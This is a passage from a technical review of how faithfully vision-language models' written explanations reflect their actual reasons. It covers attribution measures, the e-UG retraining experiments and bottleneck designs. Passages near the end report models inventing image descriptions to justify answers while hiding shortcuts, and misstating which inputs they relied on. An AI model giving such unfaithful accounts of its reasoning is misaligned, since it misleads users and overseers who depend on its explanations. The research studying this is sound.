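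Some disagreement between the measures is legitimate, as the last two rows of the table show. But if all three tracked faithfulness well, they should tend to give the same explanations higher scores. The results give no reason to trust any of them on a single example. They also do not show which measure is inaccurate, because nobody has a set of explanations known to be faithful. Averaging over a dataset reduces noise but does not correct a measure's systematic errors.

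### Adding noise, or removing words and retraining

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, proposed two tests for text-only models that produce a label and an explanation together. They applied the tests to T5 language models trained on e-SNLI and on two versions of CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions with explanations.

In their behavioural test, robustness equivalence, Wiegreffe and colleagues added random noise to the vectors that represent the input words and checked whether labels and explanations broke down at about the same noise level. They counted how many labels changed, and measured the quality of explanations by how much better a separate model predicted the correct label when it received the explanation along with the input.

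On the first version of CoS-E, the answers and explanations were fairly stable up to a noise variance of about 15 and broke down by 20. Asked what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, the model answered "have fun" with a sensible explanation up to 15. At 20, it produced no valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger".

Passing this test is weak evidence that the answer and explanation depend on the same inputs, though a failure would be more informative. Noise strong enough to ruin one output of a network will often ruin the other, whatever each depends on. If someone added independent noise of equal variance to the court and racket features, a head that used only the court features and one that used only the racket features would be equally unstable, so they would pass without sharing any features.

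The other test, feature importance agreement, uses gradients to find the input words that matter most to the label. It masks the top 10%, 20% or 30% of them throughout the dataset and trains a new model on what remains. If explanation quality drops more than it does after masking random words, the words that mattered to the label also mattered to the explanation. The test also works in reverse, masking the words that matter most to the explanation and measuring label accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues found these larger drops in both directions on all three datasets.

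This input test uses models retrained on masked text, because a model that has never seen masked text may behave oddly on it. But the result describes a new model. It shows how much useful information the masked words contained, which may differ from how the original model used them. In the toy example, masking the court in every picture and retraining would produce an answer head that relies on the racket, with no loss of accuracy, so the test would miss the original head's complete dependence on the court.

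Wiegreffe and colleagues present both properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Their test is also easy to pass, because they count any notable difference from random masking, in either direction, as agreement. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) suggests that the models may have passed because of such loose thresholds and poorly justified design choices.

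### Comparing Shapley values

Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure called CC-SHAP, which is close to attribution similarity but replaces gradients with Shapley values. The Shapley value of an input token is the average change in the output when that token joins a set of other visible tokens:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,N\}\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\left[F(S \cup \{j\}) - F(S)\right]$$

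where $N$ is the number of input tokens and $F(S)$ is the model's output when it can see only the tokens in $S$. With 20 tokens there are more than a million possible sets, so Parcalabescu and Frank sample about twice as many sets as there are tokens.

For each token of the explanation, CC-SHAP divides the Shapley values by the sum of their absolute values. It then averages these ratios across tokens and takes the cosine similarity between the averages and the same ratios for the answer. The result runs from −1 to 1, so a CC-SHAP of 0 corresponds to 0.5 on Ambsdorf's scale. Because CC-SHAP normalizes before averaging, it gives every explanation token equal weight, while Ambsdorf's sum gives little weight to tokens that hardly depend on the input.

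CC-SHAP estimates how much a model depends on its inputs from its behaviour when some of them are hidden. It does not examine internal features. Like integrated gradients, Shapley values give the court and the racket half the credit each whether either cue is enough or the answer needs both, so they don't distinguish the two cases. Parcalabescu and Frank (2025), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?*, extended the measure to image patches and used it to compare four vision-language models.

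Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP measures self-consistency, not faithfulness. Two outputs could depend on the same inputs even if the model computed them through pathways that share no parameters. They say that tests that edit the input also measure self-consistency, and they found that such tests disagree widely. For one language model on e-SNLI, the share of examples that passed ranged from 1% to 65% depending on the test, although some of the tests concerned explanations written before the answer.

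One reported advantage of CC-SHAP is that it varies little between runs. Even when the model writes a different explanation, the input contributions are almost the same. This is partly a weakness for measuring faithfulness, because two explanations that give different reasons for an answer usually cannot be equally faithful, and a good measure should often distinguish them. Comparing attributions shows which inputs the model used to produce an explanation, but does not check what the explanation means.

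### Words that do not come from the input

Many words in an explanation, such as articles and prepositions, are there for grammar and have little to do with the picture, but their attributions still count towards the total. Ambsdorf suggests leaving out any word whose total attribution falls below a threshold, but did not try this.

Content words can also come from associations the model learned in training. In one case, e-UG answered "snowboarding" about a photograph of a snowboarder and mentioned snow in its explanation. The attributions for both outputs centred on the person and the board, with almost none on the rest of the scene. The model had apparently learned that snowboards go with snow. The image score (0.97) and text score (0.99) were among the highest for any example, even though the mention of snow does not seem to come from the snowy background.

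Ambsdorf concludes that these measures may be better at confirming that a very faithful model is faithful than at ranking less faithful ones. The snowboard example casts doubt even on their ability to confirm faithfulness, because a score can be high when the explanation names something that neither output used. It would be safer to check first whether the things named in the explanation received any attribution.

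### How reliable attribution methods are

All the attribution-based measures assume that attributions correctly identify the important inputs. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for model classes as flexible as neural networks, any complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. This does not mean that every attribution is worthless, but a method's completeness does not guarantee that its attributions are useful.

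Attribution methods also disagree with one another. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between attributions for the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every method makes assumptions and that studies should report the ones they rely on, starting with the baseline.

In the toy example, changing the baseline can change the similarity score even though the model stays the same. Suppose the answer head is (½, ½) and the explanation head is (0, 1). With an empty picture as the baseline, the score is 0.85. With a picture of the court without a racket as the baseline, the score rises to 1, because the court is the same in the input and the baseline and so gets zero attribution for both heads.

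Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, while people usually want to know what would happen if something were absent. Removal tests address that question directly, but often use inputs unlike any the model has seen. Madsen and colleagues therefore require that attributions predict the effects of interventions, and that training has prepared the model for those interventions. To prepare their own language model, they train it with masked words.

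UNITER partly meets it too, since its pre-training blanked out 15% of the image regions, so removing the top 10% of regions is probably less unusual for it than keeping only the top 1%, which NLE-sufficiency also requires. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) limits its removal tests to between 10% and 30% of the image because, with larger masks, how unusual the input is can dominate the result.

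Recent results on current vision-language models suggest that gradients contain real information but are not the best guide. *AnswerMap* (2026) used several methods to choose an eighth of an image, greyed it out and counted how often a correct answer changed. On questions about text in photographs, the results for one model were:

| How the removed area was chosen | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
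| *AnswerMap*'s method, which shows the model one strip of the image at a time | 53.4% |
| Hiding one cell at a time and measuring the effect | 48.8% |
| A gradient-based relevance method | 36.8% |
| Attention maps from the best layer | 18.8% |
| At random | 8.2% |

The study did not test integrated gradients, but it cites earlier work on image classifiers in which integrated gradients scored low for faithfulness. Those networks process image patches rather than detected regions, so the result may not apply to e-UG. Still, it is a reason to treat small differences in attribution similarity with caution.

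For a specific question, running the model again may be more informative than any attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues found that simple repeated evaluations can outperform more complex methods once researchers define what they want to know. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* holds a generated response fixed, masks part of the image and recomputes the probability of a chosen word. Researchers could similarly blank out the rackets in the tennis photograph and recompute the probabilities of "tennis" and "rackets".

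## What happens when the explanation generator also receives the question and answer as text

GPT-2, the explanation generator in e-UG, receives the question and answer twice, once as plain text and once encoded in the vectors from UNITER, the answer predictor. Only the vectors contain any information about how UNITER reached its answer. If GPT-2 can write a good explanation from the text, training does little to make it use the vectors. Ambsdorf tested this by retraining e-UG without some of the inputs.

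### Why plain text is a shortcut

Suppose the human explanation for a tennis photograph is "They are holding tennis rackets", and GPT-2 has to predict the last word. GPT-2 has already learned from web text what people hold when they play tennis, so it can predict "rackets" from the answer "tennis" without the image. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct word's score is the word's predicted probability minus 1, so the training signal shrinks as the prediction improves. If GPT-2 already gives "rackets" a probability of 0.95 from the text alone, UNITER's vectors can remove only the remaining 0.05 of error.

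The vectors are also harder for GPT-2 to use, because its pre-training included nothing like them and it has to learn what they mean from the training explanations.

Information theory puts a limit on what the vectors can contribute. Let $E$ be the human explanation, $h$ UNITER's vectors, and $q$ and $a$ the question and answer as text. Even with unlimited data, a generator's average loss cannot fall below the entropy of $E$ given its inputs, which measures how unpredictable the explanation remains. Adding the vectors to the text therefore lowers this floor by

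$$H(E \mid q, a) - H(E \mid h, q, a) = I(E; h \mid q, a)$$

which is the information about the explanation that the vectors add to the text. It is small whenever people's explanations are easy to guess from the question and the answer.

The text should add almost no information to the vectors, because they include one for every word piece of the question, and a single linear layer computes the predicted answer from them. In principle, the text only gives GPT-2 this information in a more convenient form. Ambsdorf therefore expected versions of e-UG without the text to explain about as well as the original, and more faithfully.

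Many explanations in VQA-X are easy to guess without seeing the image. *e-ViL* gives the example of a woman whose activity is "surfing". The explanation that she is riding a wave on a surfboard follows from the answer.

### Text scores with fewer inputs

Ambsdorf trained six versions of e-UG on each dataset and measured attribution similarity, the rescaled cosine where 0.5 means no alignment. On e-SNLI-VE, the "question" is the sentence the system compares with the picture. The version without features has no image score because its GPT-2 has no access to the picture. The sixth version, which received only the answer, has no scores.

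| What GPT-2 received | e-SNLI-VE, text | e-SNLI-VE, image | VQA-X, text | VQA-X, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features, question and answer (standard e-UG) | 0.524 | 0.497 | 0.637 | 0.521 |
| Features and answer | 0.571 | 0.516 | 0.547 | 0.414 |
| Features and question | 0.586 | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.562 |
| Features only | 0.646 | 0.497 | 0.485 | 0.546 |
| Question and answer, no features | 0.450 | – | 0.599 | – |

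The text scores on e-SNLI-VE follow the order that Ambsdorf predicted. Removing the question raised the score by 0.048, removing the answer raised it by 0.062, and removing both raised it by 0.123. Without the features, the score fell below 0.5. The results look less impressive as cosines, which were 0.05 for standard e-UG, 0.29 with features only and −0.10 without features. In the standard system, the answer and the explanation depended on the words of the sentence in almost unrelated ways, and removing the question and answer text aligned them modestly.

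Part of the rise may follow automatically from removing the text inputs. Without them, a word can affect the explanation only through UNITER, which is also the only way it can affect the answer. If UNITER's output contains almost no information about a word, neither the answer nor the explanation can depend on it much, so the two sets of attributions become more alike. This is an improvement, because the explanation now depends only on what the answer predictor has processed, but it doesn't necessarily describe the reasons for the answer any better.

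Two of Ambsdorf's examples illustrate the difference. For a picture of people working on a building, standard e-UG explained that the men could not be making pies while working on a construction project, and its text score was 0.13. The version without the answer as text explained that the people could not be making pies while working on a roof, and scored 0.98. Both explanations give a reader much the same information. The version without the answer as text also scored 0.95 for the nonsensical explanation that a man cannot be kayaking and on a river at once.

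The prediction failed on VQA-X. If the text score tracked how far the explanation relies on shared features, the version without features should have come last. It came second, behind standard e-UG and ahead of all three versions that had features but lacked some of the text.

However, the VQA-X averages may be misleading, because scores in the two versions without the answer as text tend to cluster at both ends of the scale. These versions produced more explanations scoring above 0.9 than the version without features, despite lower averages. A score near 0 means that the same words pushed the two outputs in opposite directions. For example, when asked whether the water was calm, one reduced version answered "no" and sensibly explained that large waves were crashing on the beach, but the explanation's text score was 0.02. The two outputs can therefore share a good deal even when the average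 score is near 0.5.

The version without the question had the lowest image score, 0.414, probably also because of opposite signs. In that version, the image usually raised the answer's score but lowered the scores of the explanation's words.

### Text-overlap metrics hardly change

Ambsdorf assessed the explanations with automatic metrics. METEOR compares the words of a generated explanation with those of a human one and counts shared stems and synonyms as matches. BERTScore compares the two using vectors from a language model.

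| What GPT-2 received | e-SNLI-VE, METEOR | e-SNLI-VE, BERTScore | VQA-X, METEOR | VQA-X, BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features, question and answer | 19.2 | 81.6 | 20.6 | 86.4 |
| Features and answer | 19.3 | 81.4 | 20.9 | 86.1 |
| Features and question | 19.6 | 81.6 | 22.1 | 86.6 |
| Features only | 19.4 | 81.6 | 20.7 | 86.0 |
| Question and answer, no features | 19.2 | 81.2 | 21.6 | 86.6 |
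| Answer only | 8.8 | 75.0 | 18.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-2 did about as well with only the features as it did with the features, question and answer together, which supports the claim that the text is redundant. But it also did about as well with only the text. On VQA-X, the text-only version, which had no access to the image, beat standard e-UG on both metrics.

The explanations differ in a way that the metrics don't capture. One picture shows a person on a horse, and the sentence to judge is "A person is at a diner, ordering an omelette." Given only UNITER's features, GPT-2 explained that nobody can ride a horse while at a diner, so it had recovered both the diner and the horse from them. Without the features, it explained that being at a diner rules out being at a restaurant. For a picture of people waiting outside, the same version added that they were in a park, although nothing in its input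 indicated this. Such explanations still use mostly the words a person would use, so the overlap stays high.

CIDEr, which gives more weight to distinctive phrases, did reflect some of the loss on e-SNLI-VE, where it fell from 0.83 with features only to 0.79 without features. On VQA-X it rose from 0.66 to 0.68. None of these metrics is a good substitute for human judgement. In *e-ViL*, which compared them with human ratings of 3,566 generated explanations, METEOR's correlation was 0.44 on VQA-X and only 0.19 on e-SNLI-VE.

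### Which copy of the question matters

In standard e-UG, integrated gradients gives each copy of the question its own attributions. On e-SNLI-VE, the total attribution was positive on average for the text copy and close to zero for UNITER's copy. On VQA-X, the total was positive for UNITER's copy and negative for the text copy.

Ambsdorf concludes that standard e-UG relied more on the plain text on e-SNLI-VE than on VQA-X. This would explain why removing the text, which GPT-2 could use as a shortcut, helped on e-SNLI-VE but not on VQA-X. The evidence is suggestive but indirect. A negative total is also a sign of influence, since it means that the text copy lowered the scores of the explanation's words on balance. A total near zero can result from large contributions that cancel out.

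### The removal measures disagree

Ambsdorf's other two measures test what happens to the answer when the answer predictor loses some of its inputs. Comprehensiveness removes the inputs that mattered most to the explanation, and a large drop is good. Sufficiency keeps only those inputs, and a small drop is good.

| Measure | Standard e-UG | No question | No answer | Features only | No features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
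| e-SNLI-VE, text comprehensiveness | 0.461 | 0.383 | 0.469 | 0.386 | 0.395 |
| e-SNLI-VE, text sufficiency | 0.184 | 0.160 | 0.186 | 0.166 | 0.097 |
| e-SNLI-VE, image comprehensiveness | 0.142 | 0.090 | 0.116 | 0.111 | – |
| e-SNLI-VE, image sufficiency | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.092 | 0.149 | – |
| VQA-X, text comprehensiveness | 0.608 | 0.569 | 0.564 | 0.547 | 0.600 |
| VQA-X, text sufficiency | 0.221 | 0.205 | 0.171 | 0.200 | 0.129 |
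| VQA-X, image comprehensiveness | 0.218 | 0.191 | 0.192 | 0.210 | – |
| VQA-X, image sufficiency | 0.237 | 0.256 | 0.238 | 0.266 | – |

These results do not support the claim that removing the text makes explanations more faithful. On e-SNLI-VE, where giving the generator only features raised text similarity most, text comprehensiveness fell from 0.461 to 0.386. The generator without access to the answer predictor's features had the best text sufficiency on both datasets, by a wide margin on e-SNLI-VE, which makes it the most faithful by this measure.

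A likely reason is that both networks depend on content words. "Kayaking" and "river" are more useful than "the" and "on" to a GPT-2 that reads only text, and to almost any network that has to judge the sentence. Keeping those words then preserves the answer, even though the explanation has no connection to how UNITER used them. Shared dependence on content words could also explain the attribution similarity on VQA-X, where two networks that read the question separately still reached 0.599.

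### Why the image score stayed flat

The image score on e-SNLI-VE stayed between 0.497 and 0.516 in every version, which the design of e-UG helps explain. GPT-2 always received the image through UNITER alone, never as plain text, so removing the question and the answer did not remove another source of visual information. The image score could rise only if GPT-2 used the image features differently without the text.

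Ambsdorf, who had expected a rise, suggests that the image may have too little influence on most words of the explanation, so that the score mainly compares noise. Consistent with this, the image attributions on e-SNLI-VE were small compared with those for text, and the image scores formed a bell curve around 0.5. Removing the words that mattered most to the explanation lowered the answer's probability by 0.38 to 0.47, compared with only 0.09 to 0.14 for the image regions that mattered most.

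But the individual scores vary more than they would if the attributions were independent noise of equal size. With such noise across $n$ regions, the score would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. For 36 regions this is 0.08, so nearly all scores would fall between 0.33 and 0.67. Ambsdorf's randomly chosen e-SNLI-VE examples include image scores of 0.06, 0.11, 0.88 and 0.93. Noise could produce scores this far apart if a few regions dominate or the detected regions overlap. A real dependence on the same regions could also produce them, if the signs sometimes agree and sometimes don't. The image also matters for some words, because GPT-2 could not have mentioned the horse without it. Averaging over whole sentences may hide a few words with a strong visual basis among many with none.

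Ambsdorf's other suggestion is that the shared representation holds most of the image's information, so the answer predictor and the explanation generator can select different parts of it. The explanations written from features alone show that the features contain what both outputs need, but not that the two outputs need different things. To distinguish this reading from the first, one could blank out the regions that mattered most to the explanation. If the image has little influence, neither output should change much. If the predictor and generator select different features, the explanation should change while the answer mostly stays the same. The image comprehensiveness scores provide half of this test, but it is hard to say whether a drop of 0.11 is large without a comparison with randomly chosen regions.

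### Whether VQA-X is simply too small

Ambsdorf suspects that a lack of data explains the VQA-X result. With 3,129 possible answers, the dataset has only about nine training items per answer, while e-SNLI-VE has about 134,000 per label. With so few examples, GPT-2 may not learn to use UNITER's features when it doesn't receive the question text.

The size of the dataset is a possible explanation, but the METEOR scores count against it. GPT-2 scored 20.7 with features only and 20.6 with the question and answer added, so it apparently learned to extract enough from the features to write typical explanations. UNITER had also trained on a much larger set of questions beforehand. A simple test would be to retrain all the versions on a random 29,500 items from e-SNLI-VE. If the orderly rise in text scores disappeared, dataset size would be a good explanation.

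The type of answer may matter more than the number of examples. A GPT-2 given only the answer reached a METEOR score of 18.0 on VQA-X but 8.8 on e-SNLI-VE, because "surfing" suggests a particular explanation and "contradiction" does not. Giving GPT-2 only UNITER's feature vectors, without the text, adds a step but still allows this shortcut. GPT-2 could recover "surfing" from the vectors and write the usual sentence about a wave without using anything else in them.

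### How much weight the experiment can bear

Ambsdorf tested one architecture, with one training run per version. Scores vary widely between examples, with standard deviations near half the average on VQA-X, but each average covers many examples. With about 1,500 correctly answered questions, the standard error of a VQA-X average is a little under 0.01, and on e-SNLI-VE it is smaller still. Most of the differences between versions are therefore too large to be due to chance in which examples the test set contains. They could still be due to random variation between training runs, which can only be measured by repeating the training.

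The risk is greatest on VQA-X, where standard e-UG scored lower than Kayser and colleagues had reported, with an accuracy of 77.5% instead of 80.5% and a METEOR score of 20.6 instead of 22.1. The baseline for the VQA-X comparison may therefore come from an unlucky run. Text-only results also differed between the two studies. Kayser and colleagues' GPT-2 without the image had a METEOR score of 18.6 on this dataset, three points below Ambsdorf's version without features, although differences in set-up may explain some of the gap. Ambsdorf dropped a third dataset, VCR, because accuracy there was only 35.1%, about half the reported figure. The e-SNLI-VE run matched the published results closely, so its text scores are the most credible part of the experiment.

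Each version was also a newly trained model, so the scores show what a generator learns to do without the text, which may differ from what standard e-UG does when it has the text.

### How people rate explanations written without the picture

Ambsdorf collected no human ratings, but Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) had earlier collected them for a similar comparison in *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning*. They trained GPT-2 to explain the correct answer, either from the question and answer alone or with various kinds of visual information added. Raters judged about 250 explanations per dataset, once with the picture in view and once without it. The table gives the percentage of explanations that raters thought supported the answer. VQA-E is a question-answering dataset whose explanations come from image captions.

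| Dataset | Text-only, picture hidden | Text-only, picture shown | Best version with visual input, picture shown | Human, picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCR | 70.6 | 53.1 | 60.9 | 87.2 |
| e-SNLI-VE, contradiction | 74.5 | 46.9 | 61.0 | 80.8 |
| e-SNLI-VE, entailment | 46.3 | 46.8 | 38.1 | 77.0 |
| VQA-E | 68.3 | 47.2 | 63.3 | 66.5 |

Raters who could see the picture noticed flaws that the METEOR scores did not reflect. For contradictions, approval of the text-only explanations fell from 74.5% to 46.9% when raters could see the picture. Even so, these raters accepted about half of the explanations generated without it, which is a high baseline for any system whose explanations are supposed to be based on the picture.

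The exception is entailment, where visual input made the explanations worse. Marasović and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's explanations, which often rely on words from the missing captions. Entailment may also suit a text-only generator because the sentence is true of the picture by definition, so rephrasing it will rarely produce anything false. In a separate rating, 74% of the text-only explanations for entailment avoided mentioning things unrelated to the picture, compared with 45% for contradictions.

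Checking explanations against the image also seems to help automatic scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) had three vision-language models answer questions and explain their answers, then compared the average scores of explanations for right and wrong answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was 0.004 for a text-only measure of informativeness and 0.011 for one of plausibility. The gap was 0.106 for the share of visual details that another model could confirm in the image, but a text-only measure of how well the explanation supports the answer did almost as well, at 0.100. The largest gap, 0.161, came from multiplying the visual check by a measure of how well the explanation rules out other answers. These scores concern whether the answer is right, so a faithful explanation of a wrong answer could still score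 badly.

### Text and images in newer models

Newer vision-language models usually write the answer and the explanation as one text, so they always generate the explanation with the question as input, along with the answer if it comes first. Researchers cannot remove that input text without changing the task, and in several recent studies they remove the image instead.

*MIRAGE* (2026) reports that models given no image often justified their answers by describing one that would support them, and rarely mentioned the shortcuts behind those answers. The descriptions were not noticeably different from those that models wrote with a real image. e-UG did something similar when it placed the waiting people in a park. *Mirage Probes* (2026) tests responses to real images by running the model with and without the image, and treats similar responses as a sign that the model may not have used it. The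 sign is imperfect because a model can reach the same answer by looking at the image or by guessing without it.

The training data can contain the same shortcut. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) considered the human explanations in e-SNLI-VE too loosely tied to the decision, and replaced them with ones that a model wrote after being told the correct label. They then compared the answers Qwen-2.5-VL-7B gave before and after writing an explanation. For contradictions, agreement between the two answers rose from 58.1% to 93.5% after training on the new explanations. Liang and colleagues interpret agreement as a sign that explanations and answers are better aligned, but it could equally mean that the explanation has no effect on the answer.

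Parcalabescu and Frank found that text contributed more than the image in every task they examined with vision-language models, but that the image contributed significantly more to explanations than to answers. The text shortcut might suggest the opposite, with answers depending on the image and explanations on the text. A model may therefore answer "tennis" mostly because of the question, then rely more on the image when it generates an explanation. An explanation that mentions rackets would be accurate and grounded in the image but would misdescribe why the model gave the answer.

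Asking the models what they relied on does not solve the problem. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, two inputs at a time and asked what they would have answered from each input alone. They then ran the models on each input alone. One task was to name a film's genres from its plot summary and poster. The models' answers implied that the summary was enough by itself and the poster was not in 48.8% of cases, but this was true in only 25.5%. Their answers implied that neither input was enough by itself in 14.3% of cases, but the true figure was 38%.

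The models were no better at predicting the effect of an input they had not seen. When Javadov and colleagues supplied the missing summary or poster, a median of 70.1% of answers changed, while the models had predicted changes in fewer than 10% of cases. The film task exaggerates the effect somewhat, because adding or dropping a single genre counts as a different answer. But the actual rate of change exceeded the predicted rate in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, and in the other two no answers changed.

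## Limiting how much the shared representation can carry

If the shared features contain nearly everything in the picture, the answer and the explanation can each use a different part of them. Ambsdorf suggested restricting the capacity of these features so that the encoder has to select visual information that suits both outputs, but did not test the idea. Other researchers have built bottlenecks, mostly for other purposes. Some bottlenecks penalise the amount of information passed on, some select parts of the input, and others make named concepts or written text the only route to the answer.

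### One number for both outputs

The simplest restriction is to use fewer dimensions. Suppose the encoder in the court-and-racket model can pass on only one number, $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ stands for the court and $x_2$ for the racket. The score for "tennis" is $f(z)$ and the score for "They are holding tennis rackets" is $g(z)$, where $f$ and $g$ are any differentiable functions. With an empty picture as the baseline, the integrated gradients of the answer are

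$$IG_i = x_i\int_0^1 w_i\, f'(\alpha z)\, d\alpha = w_i x_i\,\frac{f(z) - f(0)}{z}$$

for any $z$ other than zero. The explanation's attributions are the same with $g$ in place of $f$. Both sets are therefore multiples of $(w_1x_1, w_2x_2)$. Their cosine is 1 if the two scores moved in the same direction from the baseline and −1 if they moved in opposite directions. (If either score didn't move, the cosine is undefined.) This also holds for a whole sentence, because adding up multiples over its tokens gives another multiple.

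If the shared representation carries two numbers, the answer and explanation heads no longer have to depend on the same mixture of cues. If $z_1 = x_1$ and $z_2 = x_2$, the answer head can use only $z_1$ and the explanation head only $z_2$, so the cosine can be 0 again. The same is true for any two mixtures of court and racket, as long as one is not a multiple of the other, because each head can then recover either cue. UNITER passes on hundreds of numbers for every image region.

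Even a single number restricts the heads less than the cosine suggests. Let $z = x_1 + 2x_2$:

| Picture | $z$ | "Tennis" score | Racket-sentence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Court only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Racket only | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Smooth functions can produce both columns of scores. For example, $\sin^2(\pi z/2)$ gives the "tennis" scores. The answer now depends only on the court and the sentence only on the racket, so erasing the racket removes the sentence but leaves the answer. Yet for a picture with both, each output has attributions of (⅓, ⅔), so the cosine is 1. Integrated gradients does not detect the difference because it averages gradients over values of $z$, such as 1.5, that no real picture produces.

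A linear answer head like e-UG's could not follow such a zigzag, so this example exaggerates the danger. But it shows that the number of dimensions alone does not limit how much information $z$ can carry. That limit depends on how many different values of $z$ the heads can distinguish. The derivation also assumes a linear encoder. In a deep network like UNITER, $z$ may depend on the court and the racket in different proportions along the path from the baseline, and the two heads may respond at different points on it.

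Narrowing the features also doesn't correct the wording of the explanation. If $z = \tfrac12x_1 + \tfrac12x_2$ and both scores equal $z$, each output depends equally on the court and the racket, but the sentence still mentions only rackets. The generator learns its wording by imitating people, no matter how little information from the picture it receives.

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, found something similar with explanations that are maps. Their image classifiers compute a map of coefficients, multiply it by the pixels and add up the results to get a score for each class, so the prediction is built directly from the explanation. One version, which produced the map with a very simple final stage, classified synthetic pictures of shapes accurately, but its maps picked out the relevant objects only about as well as chance. Versions with a final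 stage better suited to images picked them out much better. An explanation that fully determines the answer can still, it seems, be meaningless to a reader unless something else in the design prevents it.

### Putting a price on information

The usual way to limit information directly is the information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) writes its objective as

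$$\min_{p(z \mid x)} \; I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

where $X$ is the input, $Z$ the representation and $Y$ what the model has to predict. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Minimising the first term discards information about the input, and the second term rewards keeping whatever helps to predict $Y$. A larger $\beta$ allows more information through. (Papers differ on this: *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025) multiplies the compression term by $\beta$ instead, so there a larger value means a narrower bottleneck.)

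For a system that answers and explains, $Y$ would be the answer $A$ together with the human explanation $E$, and the reward splits into two parts:

$$I(Z;A,E) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;E \mid A)$$

The last term rewards information that helps only with the explanation. If annotators mention rackets and the answer depends on the court, the encoder will keep both whenever this reduces the loss by more than it adds to the penalty. A feature that serves both outputs is penalised only once, so the penalty favours sharing, but it does not force sharing, as Ambsdorf's proposal seems to assume it does.

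The penalty also doesn't distinguish between cues that always occur together. If every training picture has both a court and a racket or neither, encoding the court, the racket or both carries the same information and incurs the same penalty. The encoder could still depend on either cue when a picture contains only one of them.

The penalty would have a stronger effect if the encoder learned from answers alone and the explanation generator was trained afterwards, because training would then favor discarding information about a racket that the answer didn't need. However, the generator would probably write worse explanations, or mention rackets based only on the answer.

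### Selecting parts of the input

A model can also choose a few words and image regions and discard the rest. *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (Majumder, Camburu and colleagues, 2021) introduces RExC, a system that does this before it explains or answers. Like e-UG, RExC uses UNITER and GPT-2 for images, which makes RExC the most similar of these systems to Ambsdorf's proposal.

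In one RExC example, the answer is that one person in a film scene is guarding another. RExC selects the relevant parts of the image, including a weapon, and passes them to a separate model that generates background knowledge, such as that people use weapons for protection. RExC selects the most useful pieces of knowledge, and GPT-2 writes an explanation from them. A final linear layer then predicts the answer.

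Each input part has a gate $s_i$ between 0 and 1, and the part counts as selected when the gate is 1. The training loss for this stage is

$$-\mathcal{E} + \lambda_0\sum_i s_i + \lambda_1\sum_i |s_i - s_{i+1}|$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the correct answers and human explanations. The second term penalises selecting many parts, and the third penalises selections scattered over the input.

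RExC was more accurate than e-UG and wrote explanations that people preferred:

| System | e-SNLI-VE accuracy | e-SNLI-VE human rating | VCR accuracy | VCR human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-UG | 79.5 | 75.6 | 69.8 | 75.1 |
| RExC without input selection | 79.7 | 76.5 | 74.5 | 76.3 |
| RExC | 80.8 | 81.8 | 79.5 | 80.9 |

Selection appears to have helped on both datasets, raising accuracy on VCR by five points. Some of that gain probably comes from better queries to the knowledge model, since RExC uses the selected parts as its queries.

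To test whether the selected parts mattered, Majumder and colleagues removed them and retrained the model. Accuracy on e-SNLI-VE fell by 28 percentage points, compared with 13 when they removed randomly chosen parts. Keeping only the selected parts lowered accuracy by 10 points, compared with 51 for random ones. The selected parts are clearly informative, but these results don't show whether the sentence is faithful. To test the sentence, they used Wiegreffe and colleagues' noise and masking tests. RExC passed both, but they are easy to pass.

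The larger difficulty is that information can bypass RExC's bottleneck. GPT-2 and the final layer both also receive a representation of the whole input, so the answer can depend on a net that RExC never selected. The final layer also takes GPT-2's hidden state as input instead of the finished sentence, and that state may contain a good deal that the words don't express.

Even if these routes were closed, the selector itself would remain as another. RExC computes its gates from UNITER's output, which covers the entire picture and question. A selector could therefore recognise the court and, because of it, keep only the racket. Everything after that point would depend on the racket alone, so the explanation could not mention the court, even though the court was the reason for keeping the racket.

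### Text as the only route to the answer

The explain-first systems for text-only tasks derived the answer from the written explanation. Recent vision-language models make this approach more practical for images, because they can describe much more of a picture.

*Explanation Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi and Nishida, 2024) starts from a pre-trained captioning model that describes the image. A classifier then predicts the class with the help of that description. There are no human explanations to train on, so the captioner learns what to mention from the classification loss. A second loss keeps its text close to the original captioner's output.

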